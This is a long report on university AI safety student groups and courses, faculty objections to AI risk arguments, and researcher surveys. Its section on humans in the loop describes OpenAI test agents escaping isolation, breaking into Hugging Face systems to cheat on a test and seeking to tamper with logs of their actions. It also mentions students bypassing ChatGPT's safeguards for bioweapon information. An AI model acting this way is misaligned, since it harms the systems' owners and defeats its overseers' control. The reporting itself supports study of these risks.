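Lamparth's course covers much that a student group might leave out. It deals with fairness and the limits of training data as well as alignment, and one lecture is called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The syllabus notes that white men in rich countries have written much of the literature on existential risk, especially on longtermism, and says the teachers deliberately chose readings from a wider range of scholars. A student who had taken an introductory fellowship would recognise the sessions on interpretability and on supervising advanced AI, but would also have to think about who wrote the fellowship's readings.

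The course's guest lecturers have also changed. At least three of those listed in Stanford's syllabus (2024) were researchers at the university's Center for AI Safety. A year later, the guests included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only one was from Stanford.

Nobody involved has said that the student seminar led to the regular course, and the syllabuses do not credit the student group. There were personal connections, since Mukobi co-wrote a 2023 paper with Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science. Lamparth and Reuel later taught a second course, on AI governance, and Stanford's page for the winter 2025 class lists Edwards and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo as secondary instructors. The seminar may have shown that students wanted such classes, but a postdoctoral fellow who knew the subject and had the support of three professors could have created one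 without it, particularly in the year after ChatGPT's release.

Stanford has also offered a course much closer to the student group's original concerns, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*. It covers how to keep an AI far more capable than humans aligned with its operator's intentions, and leaves out bias in AI products, misinformation and malicious use. Students are advised to take a graduate machine learning course first, so it would not replace a beginners' reading group.

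### Harvard's course and its professor's other job

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also worked part time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. He opened it to Harvard and MIT students but limited places, and applicants had to complete homework before term (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*). They reproduced a version of a finding called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

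The course's head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Roughly half of the students were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. They met for three hours a week, reproduced published results and finished with about 23 research projects. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 in computing costs for each final project. Few student groups could offer all of that along with a professor, four teaching assistants and academic credit. But a club with an introductory course could still be useful to the roughly 200 interested people who did not end up in the class.

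In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), written a few weeks into the term, Barak called his second job, at OpenAI, "obviously a potential conflict of interest". He was trying to bring in a variety of speakers so that students would hear more than OpenAI's perspective. But he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he knew its methods best, including its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. He wasn't sure how well he was handling this and expected to learn more from the students at the end of the course.

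A reader was surprised that Barak had trouble finding outside speakers, and Barak replied by listing seven who had already agreed. Three worked at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind and three at independent organisations that test AI systems or research their safety. The list addresses the worry that students would hear only from OpenAI, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks AI companies and the safety organisations around them share the same assumptions, since none of the seven came from a university or from the AI ethics community.

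The class may also influence the company. In one session students wrote their own model specs, and Barak said the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to the company's spec. This would delight some students, but others might want to know beforehand that their coursework could help a company improve its product.

The end-of-term feedback was mostly warm. In the teaching assistant's summary, students expressed a fairly strong wish for more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims about AI safety. A few thought that recording the sessions discouraged frank discussion. The summary includes no complaints about OpenAI's influence. This evidence is limited because only 21 of 69 students answered the informal survey behind the summary, and the teaching assistant used ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, to write most of the summary. Harvard's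 official evaluation had 35 responses, which the teaching assistant describes as very similar.

One reader of the teaching assistant's account feared that a course so close to OpenAI would concentrate on short-term harms that might embarrass AI companies and neglect the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop. Barak's list of possible topics makes this less likely, because it included both catastrophic risks and the use of AI to build its successors. Another reader trusted Barak to handle the conflict of interest well and worried more that people with stronger fears about AI rarely get to teach such a course because of how computer science departments hire.

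At least one member of Harvard's student group took the course. Jay Chooi, who helped run the group, explained in a post with Siwek and Wang that he enrolled because he liked Barak's "refreshing takes on AI safety" and hoped to learn about threats he had overlooked. Barak doesn't credit the group with the idea for the course, and he had obvious reasons of his own to teach it.

Professors elsewhere have started related courses too. Princeton has a computer science seminar on AI safety, *COS 598A*, and MIT's *C42 AI Alignment* combines political theory with computer science. Funders have also encouraged such courses. Open Philanthropy gave two Princeton philosophers a grant to develop the seminar described in *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023). After Barak's course ended, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run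 their own versions, and said the foundation might help with administrative costs.

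## What faculty sceptics object to

Professors who would never teach an AI safety course have different reasons. Some think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or at least won't cause one for decades. Some complain that nobody can test the arguments for AI risk, or that the people who make them avoid expert review. Others accept much of the case but think other dangers matter more. An organiser needs to know which objection a professor holds, because a graph of AI progress won't satisfy someone who objects that it was posted on a forum without expert review.

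### Edwards and Luby at Stanford

Paul Edwards has raised most of these objections himself, even though he helped to run the initiative that sponsored a student AI safety group. He came to the subject through Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, who contacted him in summer 2017 about teaching a course on human extinction. Edwards, an expert on nuclear war and climate change, agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*. The course, which they first taught in spring 2019, covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative describes it as a study of the psychological, political and other barriers to preventing such catastrophes.

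Edwards, whose first book was on the military origins of AI, expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he calls "ultraserious" problems. According to Tiku, some were more interested in whether AI could become as smart as humans and destroy them. Edwards is strict about what counts as an extinction risk, and not only with AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he told The Stanford Daily that the class wasn't focusing much on the coronavirus because it was very dangerous but could not wipe out humanity.

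Stanford News (2020) reported that living through a pandemic made that kind of danger feel less hypothetical to students. ChatGPT and the models that quickly followed had a similar but milder effect on Edwards, and led him to think that AI safety deserved some attention.

Luby taught the same course and was more worried. He seemed to Tiku to be persuaded by the arguments for AI risk, and he had already reordered his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent. Technical expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, since neither man is a machine learning researcher. Both are also used to imagining the end of the world. Luby grew up in Nebraska at the site of an air command base that he considered especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles.

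### Is the danger improbable or distant?

Edwards told Tiku in 2023 that there were "too many humans in the loop" for AI to take over the computers it would need to end humanity. He expected this to remain true for "20 or 30 years".

Machine learning researchers were less confident that autumn. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. Respondents to one question gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16%, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

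A professor may object that extinction from AI is improbable. A strong reply is that even a 5% chance is serious, since few engineers would approve a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse.

The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but its 5% figure is poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Headlines reported the figure as researchers' estimate of the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, a reading that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that small changes in wording had large effects. Respondents asked about every task gave even odds that machines would be able to do them all better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about every occupation put the date at 2116. In a related study that Grace and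 colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

Another problem with the objection that AI is too far off to worry about is that the expected dates keep moving. The 2047 estimate, from the 2023 survey, was 13 years earlier than the estimate from the 2022 survey. Someone who plans to start work when the danger is ten years away may not recognise that point until it has passed. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace, whose AI Impacts team ran these surveys, replied that the results of the team's 2024 survey should be out soon.

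A smaller survey suggests that sceptics who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away" may still be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Some 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. These respondents presumably think that AI could cause a catastrophe without outdoing the best scientists, for example by helping someone make a weapon. An organiser who insists on arguing about superintelligence could lose a professor who was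 already willing to work on other risks.

Many of the doubters had a technical reason. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. In a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to do so. Both surveys predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and some respondents might well answer differently now.

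### Humans in the loop, three years later

Edwards's forecast has held up better than the reason he gave for it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test worked so that they could cheat on it. They gained the ability to run their own code on the company's servers, and continued even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

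Although people designed the test, launched the agents and could have read their messages, the agents spent several days planning and carrying out a break-in that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Humans can be in charge of a system without being involved in any particular decision it makes. Anyone who relies on Edwards's argument now has to explain where in the process humans would be involved and how quickly they would notice a problem.

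The incident is far from the takeover that Edwards rejected. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems, and into someone else's rented cloud computing environment, to get a better test score. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, so a sceptic can say that humans did intervene, as Edwards would have expected. Someone more worried can reply that this came after the break-in, and that the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, its staff also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Edwards's 20-year period has 17 years left, and one incident can't settle what will happen in that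 time.

### Can anyone test the arguments?

Critics told Tiku that claims about existential risk can sound closer to religion than research. Some researchers in Field's survey reacted similarly to a short passage about the future of technology. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote. Another complained that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph, as if trends never levelled off.

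No one can safely run an experiment to show that AI will cause human extinction. The same is true of nuclear winter, which Edwards was happy to teach. Scientists have never observed a nuclear winter, but they estimate its effects with climate models and can check parts of those models against volcanic eruptions and large wildfires. It seems fair to expect AI safety researchers to say which steps in their argument they can check, even though they can't demonstrate the catastrophe itself.

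One such step is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Researchers can look for this behaviour in existing systems. METR did not set out to test the prediction, but in its transcripts at least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Nobody had given them that goal; it was a useful step towards a good score. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

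A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that, in the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people running the test. Such cheating does not show that an agent wants wider power. The sceptic can also ask what the theory's supporters predicted beforehand and what result would have counted against them. If they treat cheating as confirmation and assume that obedient agents are only waiting for a chance to misbehave, neither result can test the theory.

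*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI could take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Twenty-two discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view. One professor wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Others pointed to the length of the tasks that AI could finish alone. These are good tests of how capable AI will become, and anyone can check the results. They provide much less evidence about whether a capable system would turn against its developers, the possibility that sceptics find most like science fiction.

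### Who checks the literature?

Edwards told Tiku that online forums worked somewhat like peer review, since authors revised their posts in response to comments, and he praised the writing as readable. But he thought the process lacked the precision of expert vetting, and he described an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world.

Forum comments arrive within hours, and everyone can read both the criticism and the reply, whereas a journal's reviewers are usually few and anonymous. But commenters choose themselves, so a post about AI seizing control of the electricity supply could attract fifty comments from people who have read the same earlier posts and none from anyone who has worked in a power station.

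Machine learning researchers aren't in a strong position to complain about work that appears before review, because they constantly post their own work that way. A University College London team looking for AI researchers to survey found 43,325 papers in four areas of AI posted to a single preprint site in about four years. The difference is that many of these authors also submit their work to conferences, where other specialists can reject it.

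Some work on AI risk has also gone through academic channels. In 2024, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", whose 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its publication counters the charge that academia has no part in the discussion. But the paper was an argument about policy, and it doesn't make everything on the forums that reaches the same conclusions reliable.

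It is also unclear who the experts are. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well. A professor of computer vision can spot a badly designed experiment, but may have no more practice than a philosopher or an economist at judging an argument about the goals of future machines. But people who know the vocabulary may have stopped noticing its assumptions, which an outsider might catch.

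Academics may also avoid the subject to protect their reputations. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that an academic who raised the possibility of runaway AI progress risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is common, a shortage of journal articles is weaker evidence about the quality of the ideas than Edwards's complaint implies, though readers would still lack the review they need.

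The complaint seems fairest about the material student groups gave beginners in 2023. According to Tiku, an OpenAI employee had developed an introductory curriculum that many groups could use, and members got free copies of books such as *The Precipice*, on existential risk. A newcomer had little chance of meeting a well-informed opponent. The Stanford course whose teacher Edwards advised was one remedy, because academics chose its readings.

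### Would sceptics change their minds if they read more?

Some organisers hope that professors are sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments. Field thinks this may be partly right, since the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The sample also included a handful of safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They knew the terms and were worried, so they would have produced some correlation by themselves.

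Field also tested whether a short reading would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell, a dramatic account of near-term AI progress, and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. The experiment was small, and a few pages can't teach much, but the result gives organisers little reason to think that emailing a professor an essay will change their mind.

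A conversation might work better. Field had taken the survey's statements from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with nearly 100 AI researchers in early 2022. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. They were divided, but when Gates followed up about six months later, roughly half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Few of the people Gates invited had agreed to talk, so those who did were probably friendlier than most, and some may have overstated the interview's effect out of politeness. Still, an interviewer can find out which objection a professor holds and respond to it, as the Georgia Tech organisers could in their one-to-one meetings.

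### Do other dangers matter more?

Edwards ranked climate change above rogue AI. Most AI researchers would probably rank other AI problems above rogue AI too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the University College London survey, asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They answered in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

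The survey had 4,260 usable responses, more than the AI Impacts survey, but from a smaller share of the people invited. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only about 5% finished it. The researchers also counted worries about "alignment and control", at 4%, separately. Some of those respondents may have feared the same catastrophe that student groups talk about, in which case the 3% figure is too low.

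O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and for hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. The warning is reasonable, but O'Donovan and colleagues aren't neutral either, and present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field. The two results can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

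The 2023 survey's findings on alignment may be more useful to student groups than its famous 5%. Grace and colleagues summarised the alignment problem as the danger that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A professor could therefore sincerely call alignment important and still decline to supervise a student's project on it.

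Supporters of AI safety work can reasonably reply that a problem doesn't have to be the worst in the world to deserve more people. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Tiku that the theoretical risks were getting too little attention, partly because people saw them as speculative, and compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. The choice also depends on the student's skills. Someone trained in machine learning may have little to offer climate science but a lot to offer AI safety, so the student could be right to work on AI even if Edwards is right about climate change. This argument doesn't work against a professor who would rather the student worked on biased or unreliable AI systems, because that work needs the same skills.

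More recent evidence doesn't support a clear ranking. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They thought five of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if people took practical steps to reduce them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These seem to fit a mix of the student groups' concerns and their critics'. Catastrophes also included outcomes far less severe than extinction, such as financial losses of over $100 billion, which a severe hurricane can cause.

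### Where professors stand in 2025 and 2026

Some prominent academics now treat the most dramatic scenarios as a serious research topic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Philip Torr of Oxford, Sheila McIlraith of Toronto, Jeff Clune of British Columbia, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. All of these except Barto had signed the *Science* article two years earlier, so they are not recent converts, and Barto's absence from that article doesn't show that he disagreed with it. A sceptic might also notice that the 2026 paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

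Edwards is a better-documented example of a professor who partly changed his mind. In 2023, he came to accept AI safety as a subject, though he remained unconvinced by the forecast.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is better understood as a "normal" technology than as a future superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues adopt the phrase and think that most AI researchers see AI the same way. Someone who holds this view can worry a great deal about AI, but will look for the danger in how people and companies use it.

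Several well-known objections date from 2023, after Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford, wrote in a letter headed *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signatories but didn't understand their fear. Yann LeCun of New York University put the probability of an AI catastrophe at under 1%. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, the machine learning professors Blake Richards of McGill and Guillaume Lajoie of the Université de Montréal, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, argued that talk of rogue superintelligence could distract people from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that work on those problems would help to prevent longer-term disasters too. All of them were discussing the AI of 2023, and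 their views may have changed since.

Academics as a group still seem more sceptical than researchers at AI companies. Field and colleagues found this in their 2025 interviews with 25 of the 182 people they invited, but only nine were academics, three of them professors. Twenty interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. Not all the academics were sceptical, though, and one professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student.

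Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched AI improve up close and seen one confident objection after another proved wrong. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These explanations could both be true, since people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company. One professor added that scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. A professor who lists many faults in the argument for AI risk may therefore still agree to help a student organiser.

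## How groups try to earn respect from machine learning students

The best-known safety groups try to win over students who are good at machine learning by presenting alignment as a hard technical problem and behaving like serious research groups. These students have many other ways to spend an evening and many well-paid careers to choose from, and a safety group asks them to spend two hours a week on a subject that some of their professors find ridiculous.

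### Selling the problem as interesting

Harvard's group took this approach from the start. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, one of its founders wrote that the group's website and meetings were "intentionally heavy on research and light on general discussion of existential risk". The founder wanted people to find the problem fascinating as well as important, and thought discussing research would also build members' skills, help them look credible to employers and make for a better atmosphere than "just talking about scary things". Davies similarly told The Harvard Crimson in 2023 that AI safety was "an interesting technical problem" that might also be one of the most important of our time.

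By autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups were recruiting through the mailing lists, Slack channels and websites of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and they reworded their advertisements for each audience. They also asked well-connected students to message their friends, including people they did problem sets with, who would probably find a study partner more persuasive than a poster.

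Organisers elsewhere have also recruited successfully through computer science departments and clubs. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that department newsletters were by far the most effective way to recruit at the University of British Columbia. Announcements in lectures did little, and two club fairs produced about 100 names but often missed the most promising students. In *I made an AI safety fellowship*, an organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, recalls reaching most of the participants in a small course with help from the university's computer science society.

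A small study suggests that machine learning researchers prefer a technical pitch. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and a collaborator showed eight introductory readings and talks to about 28 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents most liked a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Respondents complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

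Respondents knew who had written each piece, and the second-ranked piece was a talk by Gates. One reader of the study pointed out that the popular pieces put less emphasis on the possibility that AI might wipe people out, so researchers may have liked the milder claim rather than the style. Another reader objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed better presentation. Organisers who treat the study as marketing advice make the same assumption, and may never find out why knowledgeable people disagree with them.

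It is also hard to tell how much the technical pitch contributed to the Harvard group's success, because before the group existed, organisers had spent a full semester handing out copies of *The Precipice* and running dinners and reading groups about existential risk. The founder thought this earlier outreach explained a large part of the success. The group recruited its first members by individually emailing people who were already interested, and nearly all of them joined. One reader, who had previously recommended "nerdsniping" (drawing clever people in with an irresistible puzzle), wondered whether it would have worked without the earlier outreach. The autumn 2022 campaign was a better test of the pitch because it reached far more strangers.

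### Teachers, papers and punctuality

All but one of the people who led the Harvard and MIT reading groups that autumn had researched the topic they taught, and most were doctoral students. The organisers thought this improved the discussions and gave the programme "substantial credibility".

Few universities have that many suitable facilitators, and even the Harvard and MIT organisers had to recruit most of theirs over the summer. On its course page, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) now promises facilitators with research experience, including graduate students and older undergraduates. Georgia Tech's organisers recommend paying facilitators a stipend. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, they report that participants most valued facilitators who knew a lot about AI safety and were good with people.

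Groups also advertise their members' publications. AISST (2024) counted more than 24 technical papers and governance works that its members had released since June of that year, and MIT AI Alignment lists 43 papers by members and alumni. Machine learning students care about papers, and sceptical students can read a few to judge their quality. They can learn much less from the totals, because some members would have published the same work without joining a group.

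Groups can earn respect by running events well, which most organisers have some control over. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative warns other groups about typos, broken QR codes and chaotic meetings, and argues that students won't take a group's claims seriously unless the group seems serious. Good organisation isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, but first-year students can tell whether organisers do what they said they would, even if they can't yet evaluate an argument about superintelligence.

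Earning respect from machine learning students takes a lot of work. In autumn 2022, more than a dozen organisers at Harvard and MIT each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked almost full time. Harvard's group had an office, which the organisers thought made its meetings feel professional, while MIT's group met in classrooms around campus.

Georgia Tech's group has also tried events that let students do technical work straight away. In 2024–25 it ran a track on testing language models at the university's main AI hackathon, with support from Anthropic and Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons. About half of the people who submitted projects later took the introductory course or became active members. That is a high proportion, although people who chose the safety track were presumably already curious about the subject.

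The same group showed congressional staff in Washington how to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards to get information about biological weapons. The organisers said publicity about the visit improved their credibility on campus. Students could see that the group had made a real system fail, without having to accept any forecast about future systems.

### How many students stay

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the groups' organisers at the end of autumn 2022, gives the fullest account of one term's recruiting. In three months the groups had grown from one weekly meeting of about 15 people to two large organisations. Their introductory course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 in 13 reading groups. About 60 (46%) were still attending when the organisers wrote. The course was due to last ten weeks, so the final figure may have been slightly lower.

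Drop-out was significantly higher at MIT, though the organisers did not give separate numbers. They suspected that the causes were the lack of an office, a later start, fewer groups of friends taking part, and an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups. A reader suggested that ten people per group was too many. The organisers also admitted that they had concentrated on beginners and neglected activities for experienced students, especially at MIT.

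Many participants said their favourite material was recent work on interpretability, which came in weeks seven and eight, "after many participants had already dropped out!" The organisers concluded that they should introduce technical material sooner. However, only people who stayed until week seven could have picked it as their favourite. Those who left earlier might have found it as dull as the rest, or too difficult.

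Georgia Tech's figures for 2025–26 separate technical courses from policy courses:

| Georgia Tech course | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | About 58 | 39% |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | About 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

By the end, technical groups had shrunk to about 50% of their starting size and policy groups to about 85%. The organisers now suggest starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people, hoping to finish with five or six. They turned away several strong applicants in autumn because they didn't have room, which partly explains that term's low acceptance rates. They also seem to have favoured graduate students, accepting about half of the master's and doctoral applicants to the autumn technical course but only 27% of the undergraduates.

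Georgia Tech's 50% retention rate isn't directly comparable with the 46% at Harvard and MIT because the organisers measured retention differently. The Harvard and MIT organisers compared the number of people still attending with the number who had enrolled. Georgia Tech's organisers compared the size of groups at the end and the start, and called the result rough. If only the Harvard and MIT figure includes people who enrolled but never turned up, Georgia Tech's rate will look better.

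The courses differed too. At Harvard and MIT, participants did all the reading during two-hour meetings, while Georgia Tech expected people to read beforehand, and many didn't. Georgia Tech also admitted people from outside the university and taught 48 of its 126 technical participants online. The Harvard and MIT students had signed up before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people had an opinion about AI.

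The difference between technical and policy courses within Georgia Tech is more informative. The organisers found it easier to keep people engaged in person, yet the policy course kept more of its participants despite having a larger share online (27 of 43). In policy groups at Harvard and MIT, 14 of 15 participants were still attending. Technical content therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stay. People who miss a week may find it easier to rejoin a discussion of export controls than one about the inside of a neural network, or policy students may be keener.

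### Code first or danger first?

An organiser who had just helped start the University of Southern California's group described a choice between two curricula in a reply to the Harvard and MIT review. One was AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course on which Harvard and MIT had based theirs. The other came from ML Safety Scholars, a paid online summer course run by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. That course required some machine learning skills, and its students did coding projects and read published papers on topics like robustness, which is how well a system handles unusual inputs.

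The USC group had used a mixture of practical material and readings. The organiser thought that students preferred the practical material, particularly the coding, but that the reading course made a better case that AI could threaten humanity's survival this century. Many members still weren't convinced of that, so the organiser planned to move the syllabus slightly towards conceptual arguments.

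A Harvard and MIT organiser replied that advertising an AI course attracts many people who are excited about AI but don't care much about safety. The organiser thought the reading course had an advantage because it began with several weeks on safety, so these people could leave before anyone spent time teaching them machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with the regret expressed in the review that the technical material came too late. If the early weeks are meant to filter people out, some of the 70 or so departures were intended. The organisers can't know how many of those who left would have made good safety researchers if they had reached the technical material.

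Graduates of the summer course also liked the practical approach. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that they overwhelmingly enjoyed reading papers and found the programming hard but useful. One student said that summarising papers felt like "roleplaying as a researcher". Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. But the course also included conceptual readings on existential risk, and 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, so these results can't show that coding exercises alone would persuade a newcomer.

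Organisers are also wary of the work that hands-on content involves. In the 2024 poll reported in *AI Safety University Organizing*, they voted seven to two and a half against the claim that even introductory courses should have it. Some had found that few people finish coding exercises at home.

Advanced coding programmes have had mixed results. Many groups borrow exercises from ARENA, a programme that trains alignment research engineers. Georgia Tech's group offered support on request to about 40 people working through them, only two of whom still work with the group. At the University of British Columbia, 15 participants met in person for four hours a week, with dinner provided and a doctoral student to help. They mostly kept coming, although they only got halfway through the opening chapter. Georgia Tech's organisers decided that a demanding curriculum needs close contact, and replaced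 their programme with two- or three-hour workshops on particular topics.

They are also changing the introductory course, but in the opposite way to what the Harvard and MIT organisers recommended. It will spend more time on strategy and the reasons to work on AI safety, and less on technical problems and papers. They want future speakers to make the case for AI safety, because some past speakers explained their own papers and audiences found those talks narrow and hard to follow.

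Both groups could be right about their own students. Harvard and MIT had recruited from advanced classes and had doctoral students to explain the papers. Georgia Tech had a more mixed audience, and its organisers cared a great deal about whether students changed career. That is a lot to ask of someone who enjoyed a session on interpretability but doesn't see why it matters. Even MIT AI Alignment did not move entirely to technical material. Its spring 2026 syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, has eight main topics, of which the first is how quickly AI is advancing and the sixth is interpretability.

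### Does the technical pitch hide the purpose?

It is honest to start with the interesting part, and most good teachers do. The worry is that a student might join what looks like a machine learning reading group and find out weeks later that the organisers fear human extinction and hope the student will change career.

Harvard's early website deliberately played down existential risk, but the group did not hide the subject from its members. According to its founding post, any introductory course would "necessarily include discussion of risks from unaligned AGI". Today, AISST's *Our Mission* states that the group exists "to reduce catastrophic risks from AI". AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, is more direct. Its 2026 syllabus mentions catastrophic risks and calls the course a "first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research" just above the link to apply,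 so students can see the course's purpose before they sign up.

The University of Buenos Aires group was less open at first. One of its founders said the group hadn't emphasised catastrophic risks much and had described its course as exploring AI's risks and effects on society. The readings then introduced the heavier topics, which made it "more of a gradual realization" for participants. The description was accurate but incomplete, and a student deciding whether to join would have wanted to know that the course would cover those topics.

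In the 2024 poll, organisers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk. They also voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach, "including being ~doomy". The second result is hard to interpret because the question combined being truthful with sounding doomy. An organiser who thinks catastrophe unlikely could honestly vote against sounding doomy, while one who privately expects the worst might have voted the same way to avoid scaring people off. A fair standard would be to state the group's main concern and its career aims before people apply, and to answer honestly when someone asks how worried the organisers are.

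It is more awkward when a group keeps to technical topics on campus but sends its keenest members to events where people talk very differently. *Are we cooked?*, a post by a student in Carnegie Mellon's group, describes a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups held in March 2026. The Carnegie Mellon group rarely discussed what the post calls "short-term threats", apparently meaning the arrival of superintelligence within a few years, because people on campus were less inclined to talk that way. At the workshop, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill over a billion people in various scenarios.

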